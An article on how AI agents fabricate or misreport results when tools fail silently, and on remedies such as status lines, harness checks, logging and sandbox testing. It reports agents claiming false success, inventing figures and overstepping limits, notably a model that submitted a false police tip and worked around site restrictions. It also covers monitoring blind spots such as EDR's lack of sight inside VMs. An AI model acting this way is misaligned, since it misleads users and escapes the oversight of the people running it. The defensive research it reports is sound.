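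The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a typical instruction for a deployed agent, to base its answer on the value from the tool. Overall, 14.10% of the replies were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
| - | - | - |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
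| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response without the field needed | ok | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

Each row covers 86 questions. The researchers left out 336 others because the tool didn't offer the requested field, so some refusals were truthful. The two zeros together cover 172 replies, so a true rate of 1% or 2% would still fit the data. The 45.3% includes replies that repeated the placeholder as though it were the answer. A shop owner who reads "Gross sales were [REDACTED]" will know that something is wrong, but wouldn't know it from reading an invented figure.

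Other experiments found more false answers after a tool openly reported an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and shell commands, and injected faults in 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. This happened in 11.1% of runs with a non-zero exit code and 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied access to a file. The tasks had several steps and another route to the answer, so an agent could get past the error and make an unrelated mistake later, which may account for some of the 11.1%.

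Pressure from the user also affects whether a model reports a failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request together with a tool call that had visibly failed, and people labelled the 3,600 replies. Without special instructions, 22.8% of the replies claimed a success that had not happened. In the three larger models, the rate was near zero when the request was neutral, but 85% when the user insisted on a choice between fixed answers. The neutral and insistent requests came from different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, an owner who writes "just tell me whether we passed 200, yes or no" makes it harder for the model to report that gross.py crashed.

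### Wrong results that look normal

The shop's wrong total of 150 has no error status and no strange characters. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested faults of this sort. Six models worked on 24 tasks with several steps, such as booking travel or managing files, in simulated systems that recorded every change. In each faulted trial, one tool call went wrong. Three of the faults returned an error message: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a wrong value of the right type, for example a number that was off by 20% to 60%. (150 is 25% below 200.)

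Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 were usable. In most of the others, the agent never called the tool that was due to fail.

| What happened | Trials | The agent treated the result as a problem |
| - | - | - |
| The tool returned an error | 936 | 91.3% |
| The tool returned a plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Nothing was wrong | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents often report problems that don't exist. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the wrong-value trials even without the wrong value, then the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining trials.

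A model judged from the agent's text whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgment matched a person's on 86% of the 92 trials that both had labelled. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it.

Wrong values did little damage to the simulated systems because the agents mostly repeated them in their reports instead of acting on them. This would not protect the shop, because its only product is the report.

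Kaynar and colleagues found the same weakness with real files and databases. Partial data caused the most fabrication, in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the answer was 48,750. To check that the data itself was responsible, they kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal.

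In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in only 7% of runs. False answers usually come from an agent accepting bad data the first time and building on it, not from a long series of retries.

Across all nine types of fault, models fabricated answers in 17.3% of runs on average, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. These rates cover only runs with a deliberately introduced fault, and most production runs have no fault. If one production run in 50 had such a fault, about one run in 290 overall would end in a fabricated answer, or about 35 a day for a service that handles 10,000 questions a day.

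Larger models show the same pattern. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the tools a task needed with broken ones but left another route to the answer. All four models in this comparison, including GPT-5.4, were least accurate when the broken tools returned useless values without an error. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% with no replacements to 11.36% in the hardest setting. That setting mixed several kinds of broken tool and left only the longest route open, so silent failure explains only part of the drop.

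It is unclear whether models that reason at length before answering do better. In Kraishan's trials, they noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than similar models without extended reasoning, though they changed their next action more often. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to act without writing out any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. They tested the same agent with and without reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared separate models or modes. Kraishan's method may also miss faults that a model notices while reasoning but leaves out of its message. A team shouldn't pay for a reasoning model on the assumption that it will catch bad data.

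### Does it help to ask the model to check?

Kraishan added a line to the prompt for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking them to check briefly after each tool call whether the result was what they expected. The added line made no measurable difference. When the tool results contained plausible but wrong values, the models noticed 60.6% of the faults without the line and 59.6% with it.

Sethi and colleagues had far more success with a different instruction, which requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. The instruction also lists what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse.

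These results are compatible, mainly because the faults were different. Most of Sethi's silent failures are obvious on inspection because the value is missing, blacked out or gibberish. The instruction makes the model check the value and gives it something to write when there is no answer. Kraishan's wrong values look plausible, so an agent that checks whether 150 is a reasonable total for a small shop will conclude that it is.

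The form of the instruction probably matters too. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to verify the tool's output without naming a failure state, dishonest replies fell to 6.54%, or to 4.51% when this replaced the original instruction to rely on the tool. So a plain request to check can help with visible faults, but less than a required status line does. Kraishan's agents were also in the middle of longer tasks, where a general reminder may have less effect.

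Kaynar and colleagues tried their own instruction, telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when access was denied, but went from 38% to 40% when data was partial. An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

Nobody has tried Sethi's status line on Kraishan's faults. A model that had printed 150 would probably write "OK" above it.

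The status line is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort and many prompts don't cover tool failures. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one framework, CrewAI, 24.67% of replies were dishonest. On the half of the subject areas held back for testing, adding the status line reduced CrewAI's rate from 28.29% to 6.09%.

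Software can read the line too. More than 99% of the replies marked "FAILED" were honest, while nearly half of those that left the line out contained a fabrication. A harness should therefore treat a missing line as a failure. For the shop, the instruction might be:

```text
Begin your reply with "total_status: OK" or "total_status: FAILED".
Write FAILED if the program stopped early, printed no total,
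or skipped any order without listing it.
```

Zhu and colleagues tested a longer version, in which the model has to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. False claims of success fell from 22.8% without instructions to 9.3% with a general instruction to be honest and 0.8% with the four fields. For Claude Sonnet 5, the three rates were 34.0%, 3.0% and 0.0%. The format and the wording changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced the false claims.

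Every tool call in both experiments failed, so a model that always reported failure would have had a perfect score. Before relying on either instruction, a team should also test it on requests where the program works and count how often the model rejects a correct total.

### Can a second model catch the mistake?

Many teams have another model read the agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows how unreliable this can be. It checks for false successes by comparing each agent's claim with the system's state afterwards.

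One set of records came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as payments, email and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, and separate tests check what actually changed. In the 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded a status, it recorded "success" 75.8% of the time. The models were old and included GPT-4o, and Advani excluded two agent designs that always record success.

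Newer models did better on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, but they varied widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Most runs succeeded, so false successes made up about 6% of all runs across the eight models (616 of 9,876).

Advani then asked five models to judge a sample of the τ²-bench runs, using several prompts. Each judge's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1, but no combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65. Giving the judges a full description of what the task required didn't help.

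The judges gave too much weight to confident wording. A closing message such as "your refund has been processed" made them more likely to accept the run, whatever had happened in the database. False successes contain this kind of message because the agent writes that it has finished when it has not.

On AppWorld, the judges' best score was 0.54 and some scores were below 0.3, but this is weaker evidence because the test contained only failed runs. The judges had to decide whether each task was complete, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5 if it was equally sure of each answer.

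A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in past τ²-bench runs, did much better than the judges. When each method could flag 10% of runs for a person to review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse on a type of customer service it hadn't seen in training.

A second model is more useful when ordinary code does most of the checking. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that simply asked a model whether the agent's answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. The improved monitor has two parts. After an error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows the agent's steps and can send it advice. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor goes through a series of checks:

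1. If the task asks for a sum, count or average, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' output. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate it.
3. A model checks only whether the answer addresses the original question.

An agent whose answer fails can revise it once. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulted runs, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor added about six model calls per run.

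The monitor was least effective with partial data, where the agents needed it most. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Most of those runs produced no error, so the monitor usually didn't intervene. Recalculating a total doesn't reveal missing rows either, because the total matches the rows the agent received. If the shop's export stopped after the first order, recalculating from the same file would give 120 again, so the application still needs to compare the row count with the shop's database.

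### Withholding a suspect result

Finding a bad result isn't enough if the agent reports it anyway. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies this problem with web services that ignore part of a request. For example, a program might ask for the number of Leeds orders paid for by card, but misspell the name of the payment filter. Some services then count all the Leeds orders and return a normal response. Of the 15 public research services tested, 11 had at least one silent fault of this general kind.

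SilentGuard makes the harness send two extra requests and compare the counts. Suppose Leeds has 30 orders, 12 of them paid by card. A working service returns 12 for card payments and 18 for other methods, which add up to 30. A service that ignores the payment filter returns 30 both times, which adds up to 60. The mismatch proves there is a fault without needing the right answer for comparison. If the check fails twice, the harness withholds the number and accepts only counts that have passed. The check assumes that every order has a payment method. An order without one might fall into neither group and cause a false alarm.

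In the main experiment, seven open models had to count records in a faulty catalogue. Without protection, they gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. The authors then added a judge model and varied two things, whether it could see the result of the extra requests and whether the harness enforced its verdict:

| | The judge only advises the agent | The harness withholds what the judge rejects |
| - | - | - |
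| Judge without the extra requests | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| Judge with the extra requests | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

The judge needed both to see the evidence and to have the power to do more than advise. When it saw the evidence but could only advise, it flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, and the agents reported the flagged count anyway in 77.4% of those. The agents did seem to register warnings. In a version where the harness itself warned them, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. An owner is better off reading "31 orders, but a consistency check failed" than just "31 orders", although both count as wrong in the study.

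Agents give wrong answers partly because they assume they have to give a number. With a warning alone, 70.1% of answers were wrong. Also allowing agents to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the error rate to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. With SilentGuard, the error rate was 1.7%, and no model exceeded 4%.

SilentGuard often leaves users without an answer, but for a shop's accounts, the drop in wrong answers is worth it. During faults, it also reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, because agents sometimes find the right count by another route and SilentGuard can block those answers too. When nothing was wrong, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. By the authors' calculation, if a quarter of runs were faulty, unprotected agents would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong.

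The 1.7% applies to faults that the count check can detect. Another test used six kinds of fault that were written after the system was finished, and ran them through the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. When the harness was allowed to work out a replacement value, it sometimes marked wrong values as verified. A harness should therefore withhold a bad number and leave any new attempt to the agent.

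Turning a silent failure into an error can work better still. When agents received slightly wrong instructions for nine real services, 89.8% of their answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. SilentGuard checked each filter name against the service's published list and rejected unknown names before sending the request. Wrong answers fell to 21.3% and correct ones rose to 69.5%, since an agent that learns its filter name is wrong can usually fix it. Turning on pipefail, or making pandas raise an exception for chained assignment, also turns silent failures into errors in the shop's programs.

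The studies measured different things, so the rows below show what each remedy did in its own test and don't rank them:

| Remedy | What the study measured | Without | With |
| - | - | - | - |
| "Check each result" (Kraishan) | Plausible wrong values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Required OK or FAILED line (Sethi and colleagues) | Dishonest replies | 14.10% | 0.87% |
| Four required fields (Zhu and colleagues) | False claims of success | 22.8% | 0.8% |
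| Monitor with code checks (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Warning from the harness (Dip and colleagues) | Wrong counts | 74.0% | 70.1% |
| Withholding by the harness (Dip and colleagues) | Wrong counts | 74.0% | 1.7% |

### Are newer models better?

Many of the models in these experiments were small or at least a generation old. The best evidence on stronger ones comes from Dip and colleagues, who ran part of their test on three versions of GPT-5.6. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. With SilentGuard, no model's rate exceeded 1.4%. A plain warning cut Sol's rate to 11.3% but barely changed Luna's. These runs took place on a company's internal platform, and the authors can't release the logs.

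In the same test, instructing the three models to run the count check themselves nearly eliminated wrong answers but also made the models too cautious. On tasks where nothing was wrong, their accuracy fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

Anthropic's models seem to have improved in some respects. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models often made up the output of a shell or database they didn't have. On prompts that required a missing tool, Mythos Preview avoided inventing things 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the report on Claude Fable 5, in which 4.6% of the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

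But progress hasn't been steady. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often follows a developer's instructions to lie. Telling the shop's agent to always give the owner a figure is a mild form of such pressure.

### Agents that run their own programs

In most of these experiments, a tool written by the researchers returned the bad value. The shop's agent is more likely to be misled by its own program, for example one that fails to set refunds to zero. The agent can read and rerun that program, so it has a better chance of finding the fault than when a remote service returns a wrong number. But since the agent wrote the mistake, it may repeat the same reasoning when it checks.

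There is less evidence on this case, and it comes from software development. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims that agents made about their own work. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the agent's success. In one example, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong branch and reported that it was done. The tests didn't cover the upload, and the change the user had asked about was still missing.

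*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the record of what had happened. Nine reports contained claims that the record didn't support, and all nine described the work as complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program without having run the final version. In another 21 reports, the agent said that the work had failed or was only partly complete, and none of these conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the reliability of Sethi's "FAILED" line. When the shop's agent reports that it couldn't calculate the total, the application can generally accept that and reserve its checks for reports of success.

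## What should be logged, and who should read it?

Suppose the owner asks for gross sales and the agent reports 150. A month later, the owner writes in because the shop's accountant has 200. The container no longer exists, and if someone asks the question again, the model may write a different program.

A total of 150 could have several causes. The model may have left out the step that turns refunds into zero, or written code that works in pandas 2 but not in pandas 3. The program may have read an incomplete copy of orders.csv, or it may have printed 200 and the model misreported it. Each cause needs a different fix, and the team can tell them apart only if it kept the code, the package versions, a fingerprint of the input file and the agent's reply.

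### What one run should leave behind

| What to record | What it helps to settle later |
| - | - |
| Request, session and run identifiers | Which program produced which answer |
| The exact code and the command that started it | Whether the program did what the owner asked |
| Image digest and package versions | Whether a library change altered the result |
| Limits and network policy in force | Whether the run had enough time, memory and access |
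| A hash of each input file | Whether the program read the right data |
| Standard output, standard error and exit code | What the model had to go on |
| The reason for stopping | Whether the program ended by itself or something killed it |
| Network requests, allowed and refused | Whether data could have left, or a needed figure never arrived |
| Artifacts, with their own identifiers | Which file the owner received |
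| The reply to the user | Whether the answer matches the output |

For a correct run of gross.py, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "request_id": "req-8841",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "shop-17-conv-203",
  "run_id": "run-14",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "run_python",
  "started": "2026-12-04T09:12:03Z",
  "duration_seconds": 2.1,
  "command": "python gross.py",
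  "code": "import pandas as pd\n\norders = pd.read_csv(\"orders.csv\")\n...",
  "image": "sha256:<digest>",
  "packages": {"pandas": "2.2.3"},
  "limits": {"seconds": 60, "memory_gb": 2, "processors": 1},
  "inputs": [{"path": "orders.csv", "sha256": "<hash>", "rows": 3}],
  "stdout": "200",
  "stderr": "",
  "exit_code": 0,
  "status": "completed",
  "network": {"policy": "none", "allowed": [], "refused": null},
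  "artifacts": [],
  "reply_to_user": "Gross sales were 200, counting refunds as zero."
}
```

The example shortens the code and lists one package, but a real record should contain the whole program and every package version. Unlike ordinary software, which is kept in version control, model-generated code may exist only in the log.

A hash can confirm that a file is the one the program read, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. To rerun gross.py next month, the team needs either a saved copy of orders.csv or a database that can produce the same export.

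The value "null" under "refused" means that nothing recorded connection attempts, because this container has no proxy. An empty list would mean that the program made no attempts. A team that wants to see the attempts can use a proxy that refuses every connection and a firewall that logs attempts to bypass the proxy.

The harness gets the reply only after the run ends, so it has to add that field later, using the request identifier. If variables survive between runs, the team also needs the records of all earlier runs in the session.

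### Why the log belongs outside the sandbox

Generated code can change or delete any file its sandbox lets it write, including a log. It may do this by accident, for example by clearing a folder before saving a chart. The strict Docker command for gross.py also deletes the container, and any log inside it, when the program ends. A program that runs out of memory stops before it can write a last line to the log.

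The harness should write the log and store it on another machine, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them.

A program's own report that it succeeded is weak evidence. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, describes a weekly review job that recorded its model call as successful in its status file even when the call had failed. When the call failed, the job sent out leftover headings as if they were the review, and this went on for weeks.

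Log messages also have to stay out of the data that models read. In the same system, a logging function printed to standard output, which another program collected as material for a summary. After an encoding fault, that material filled with "HTTP Error 400" messages. The model writing the summary turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the owner received it as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send log messages to standard error instead.

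### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The names in the sample record that begin with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. One question to the shop's agent might produce a span for the whole request, with spans inside it for each call to the model and each run of code. Axiom, a company that sells log storage, lists the suggested names for these spans, such as "execute_tool" followed by the tool's name for a tool call.

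Common field names let a team change its monitoring product without rewriting its harness, but OpenTelemetry's names for generative AI may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop faster. On 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the old pages are no longer maintained, so a team that copies field names from them may copy outdated ones. It makes sense to use the names now, note which version of the conventions they came from, and keep the translation from the harness's own fields in one place. The team will probably need its own names for details of the sandbox, such as its limits and refused requests.

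The default settings matter more than the names. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that the OpenTelemetry software for OpenAI's models records prompts and answers only if a developer turns that setting on. Without it, the shop's log would show that a model answered at 9:12 but not what it answered. This default protects privacy but makes bad answers harder to investigate. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, an engineer usually has to read the prompt and the answer, which are the sensitive part, to find out why a model gave a bad answer.

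### Who notices a silent failure

A complete log doesn't help if nobody reads it. The best evidence on who finds silent failures comes from Wu's study of a personal assistant that had run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collected notes, called models from eight providers and sent summaries to the owner through chat apps. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks of its configuration and behaviour.

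Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was broken while every automatic indicator looked normal. People discovered roughly 70% of them by reading what the system had sent and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived.

The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved notes under a file name that the system reserved for control messages. This switched on a mode in which every reply to the owner came out empty. In the longest, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. Investigators spent weeks on wrong explanations, partly because macOS also blocked their diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. A log needs separate values for "found nothing" and "could not look", which is why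 the sample record includes a "null".

Some of the failures did produce a message. One component couldn't find a settings file and ran without it for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included this cause, but the error then passed through three programs, and each dropped part of the explanation. An alert should include the original cause, because the person who receives it can't act on it otherwise.

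Alerts also failed along with the systems they monitored. During a nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours filter held back urgent messages, one monitor logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was working. Wu now sends alerts about the messaging gateway through a channel that doesn't depend on it. The shop's team should do the same, so that alerts about a harness crash don't depend on the harness.

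A passing check doesn't prove that anything was checked. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered the problem only after deliberately breaking something and seeing that a new check didn't react.

Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how well the automatic checks worked. None of the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught its incident, though two would have given a partial warning. The checks added afterwards blocked all or much of the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. Automatic checks seem good at stopping known failures from recurring but poor at finding new kinds.

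These figures describe one system with one owner over eight weeks. Wu counted only failures that had escaped the tests, so the tests were bound to look bad. The 70% is approximate and may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper, and no independent person checked the categories. Failures that nobody had noticed by June are missing, so the longest may have lasted well over 60 days. A shop's agent that answers single questions could fail in different proportions. Even so, the study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still fail in ways a user would spot.

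Wu responded by spending 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as a user would, with no programming allowed. These readings continued to find more than the automatic checks did. Reading works best for faults that affect many answers, such as a wrong package version, and is much less likely to find rare ones. If one answer in 290 is wrong, someone who reads 50 random answers a week has about a 16% chance of seeing a wrong one that week. The team should therefore read a random sample plus any runs that look suspicious, such as those with a refused request, a failed output check or several attempts.

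Readers who know the business can also catch errors that an engineer may miss. An engineer has no reason to doubt a total of 150, but the shop's owner may remember selling goods for 200 that morning. A button that reports a wrong figure along with its request identifier lets every owner help check the most important field in the log.

| Reader | What to read | When |
| - | - | - |
| Automatic rules | Refused requests, failed checks, unknown statuses | During the run |
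| Security staff | Unexpected destinations and attempts to reach forbidden files | As soon as a rule raises an alert |
| An engineer | Runs that a rule or a user has flagged | Daily |
| Someone who knows the business | Answers and files as users received them | Weekly |

A model can help read the logs, with some caution. Wu's system uses one to criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including an invented story, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off. Models that read logs can also be attacked through the text that logs contain from users, files and websites. When staff at Anthropic discussed a working attack prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might follow it. The staff added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text. A model that reads logs should have no tools except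 one for flagging records to a person.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had far more staff and tools for this work than a typical product team, and some unwanted actions still went unreported for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
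- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company said the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour was much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

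The best-known case occurred on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

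That was 81 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed and how much after, but a team should measure both. Wu recommends recording for every incident how long it went unnoticed and who noticed it.

A case like this is hard to find in a log because nothing technical went wrong. The model used its browser to submit a form, so a search for break-ins or error codes would miss it. A rule that flags every form sent to an outside website would have found it, and a better rule would hold the form until a person approves it.

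Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Suspending access is a blunt remedy that hinders any test that needs the real web, but it prevents the action, whereas a better log would only have shortened the delay.

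### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers. It monitors which programs start and which files they open, and alerts the security team to anything suspicious. EDR can still monitor code in a process sandbox, because the code runs as an ordinary process on the host.

A virtual machine hides the activity inside it from security software on the host. When businesses evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't see inside it. Anthropic answered that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps the security software out. The EDR sees a single hypervisor process and can't inspect anything running inside it. If gross.py opened every file in the shared folder, the host might show only that the virtual machine was busy.

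Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators collect Cowork's event logs afterwards in OpenTelemetry format, which the company concedes "is not the same as live monitoring". If an agent sends a customer list to an outside address at 9:12 and the security team collects the log at 10:00, they can investigate the transfer but can't stop it. With live monitoring, a rule can block the action or end the run, as Anthropic's monitor for its own tests does.

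Reading the log later may not reveal an attack. According to Anthropic, once malicious text has caused an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, even though the inspection takes time and sometimes misses an attack. A small, fast model can do the inspection.

A team that runs the harness outside the virtual machine can send each tool call to the security team's system as it happens, which restores part of the security team's view. The harness can record the command "python gross.py" and the program's text, but not which files the program opens. Monitoring software inside the virtual machine could record those, though code that gained full control of the machine could switch it off. A company that uses a provider's hosted sandbox can't install anything on the provider's host,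 so it depends on what the provider returns and on its own harness.

### Secrets, personal data and volume

A detailed log is a security risk. Generated code can print an access key, and an error message can include the customer record that caused it. The log would then hold copies of data the sandbox was meant to protect, often in a place that more people can read.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox keeps most of them out of the logs. The harness can also search each record for the team's known keys and remove them before saving it. Personal data is harder to remove, because software can't always detect a name or a complaint about a delivery. Logging a hash of the input file instead of a copy helps, but a hash of a short, predictable file isn't anonymous, because someone who suspects that the file contains a particular phone number can hash that guess and compare the two hashes.

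Deleting records early protects customers but can remove evidence needed to investigate a failure. Wu found that the quality of an investigation depended on how long the logs were kept. The longest failure in Wu's study lasted 60 days, so a team that deletes everything after 30 would have lost the records from when it began. Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days, and a team with its own log can choose a different period.

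A sensible compromise is to split the record. Identifiers, versions, limits, hashes, exit codes and statuses contain little personal data, so a team can keep them for a year. Code, output and replies can go into a separate store with stricter access and be deleted sooner, such as after 30 days, unless the run is under investigation. If the team has promised to erase customers' details, it has to erase them from that store and from the saved copies of orders.csv.

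Log volume is mostly a problem for the people who read the logs. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day with three runs each, and the harness caps each run's output at 40,000 bytes. A day's output would be at most 1.2 GB, which is cheap to store. But a person who reads one record a minute for eight hours would get through 480 of the 30,000 records, or 1.6%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a larger search, of 481 million transcripts, after the break-ins. The company first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained, about 2% of the total. The transcripts that its first review had missed were found only in August, when staff were gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. By then the evidence of the January incident was about seven months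 old. If every record has a separate field for network connections, a simple query can find each run that reached an outside address, so no one has to interpret the text.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main logging duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in regulated products and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, deciding school admissions and judging creditworthiness.

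Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes and monitor how the system works. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't prescribe particular fields. Both the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider's 30-day container storage therefore can't serve as the log for a high-risk system.

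The Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The new dates take effect only if the EU formally adopts them, so a team with a system in either group should confirm the date in the official text.

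Adding up a shop's orders isn't on the list of high-risk purposes, but if the owner starts using the same agent to rank job applicants, that use may well be, even though the sandbox, harness and model are the same. The log should therefore include what the user asked for, so that the team can notice when the agent's use has changed.

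## How can a team test the sandbox before an agent uses it?

Many of the faults that appear in a log existed before the agent ran anything. A short program can find them if it runs inside the sandbox, from the same image and under the same account as the agent's code.

A team needs to test how the sandbox behaves as well as read its configuration, because a setting may not work as described. Anthropic's sandbox software for Claude Code takes a list of allowed network destinations. An empty list was supposed to block all access, but in versions before 0.0.16 it left the network open. A reviewer would have approved that setting, but one request from inside the sandbox would have exposed the fault. Anthropic also concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the misconfigured security tests of 2026 sooner.

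The account used for testing matters because permissions and firewall rules often apply to only one account. An administrator who tests by hand may be able to read a file that the agent can't, or reach a website that the firewall blocks only for the agent.

### Fifty-one tests from inside

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 small Python tests that attempt what untrusted code might do. Nineteen look for information such as environment variables, 17 try to read or change files, and 15 try to contact outside services or do damage, such as by shutting down the machine. The riskier tests use harmless substitutes, such as checking for permission to write to a file instead of overwriting it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of isolation software, calls the suite the closest precedent for testing sandboxes in this way.

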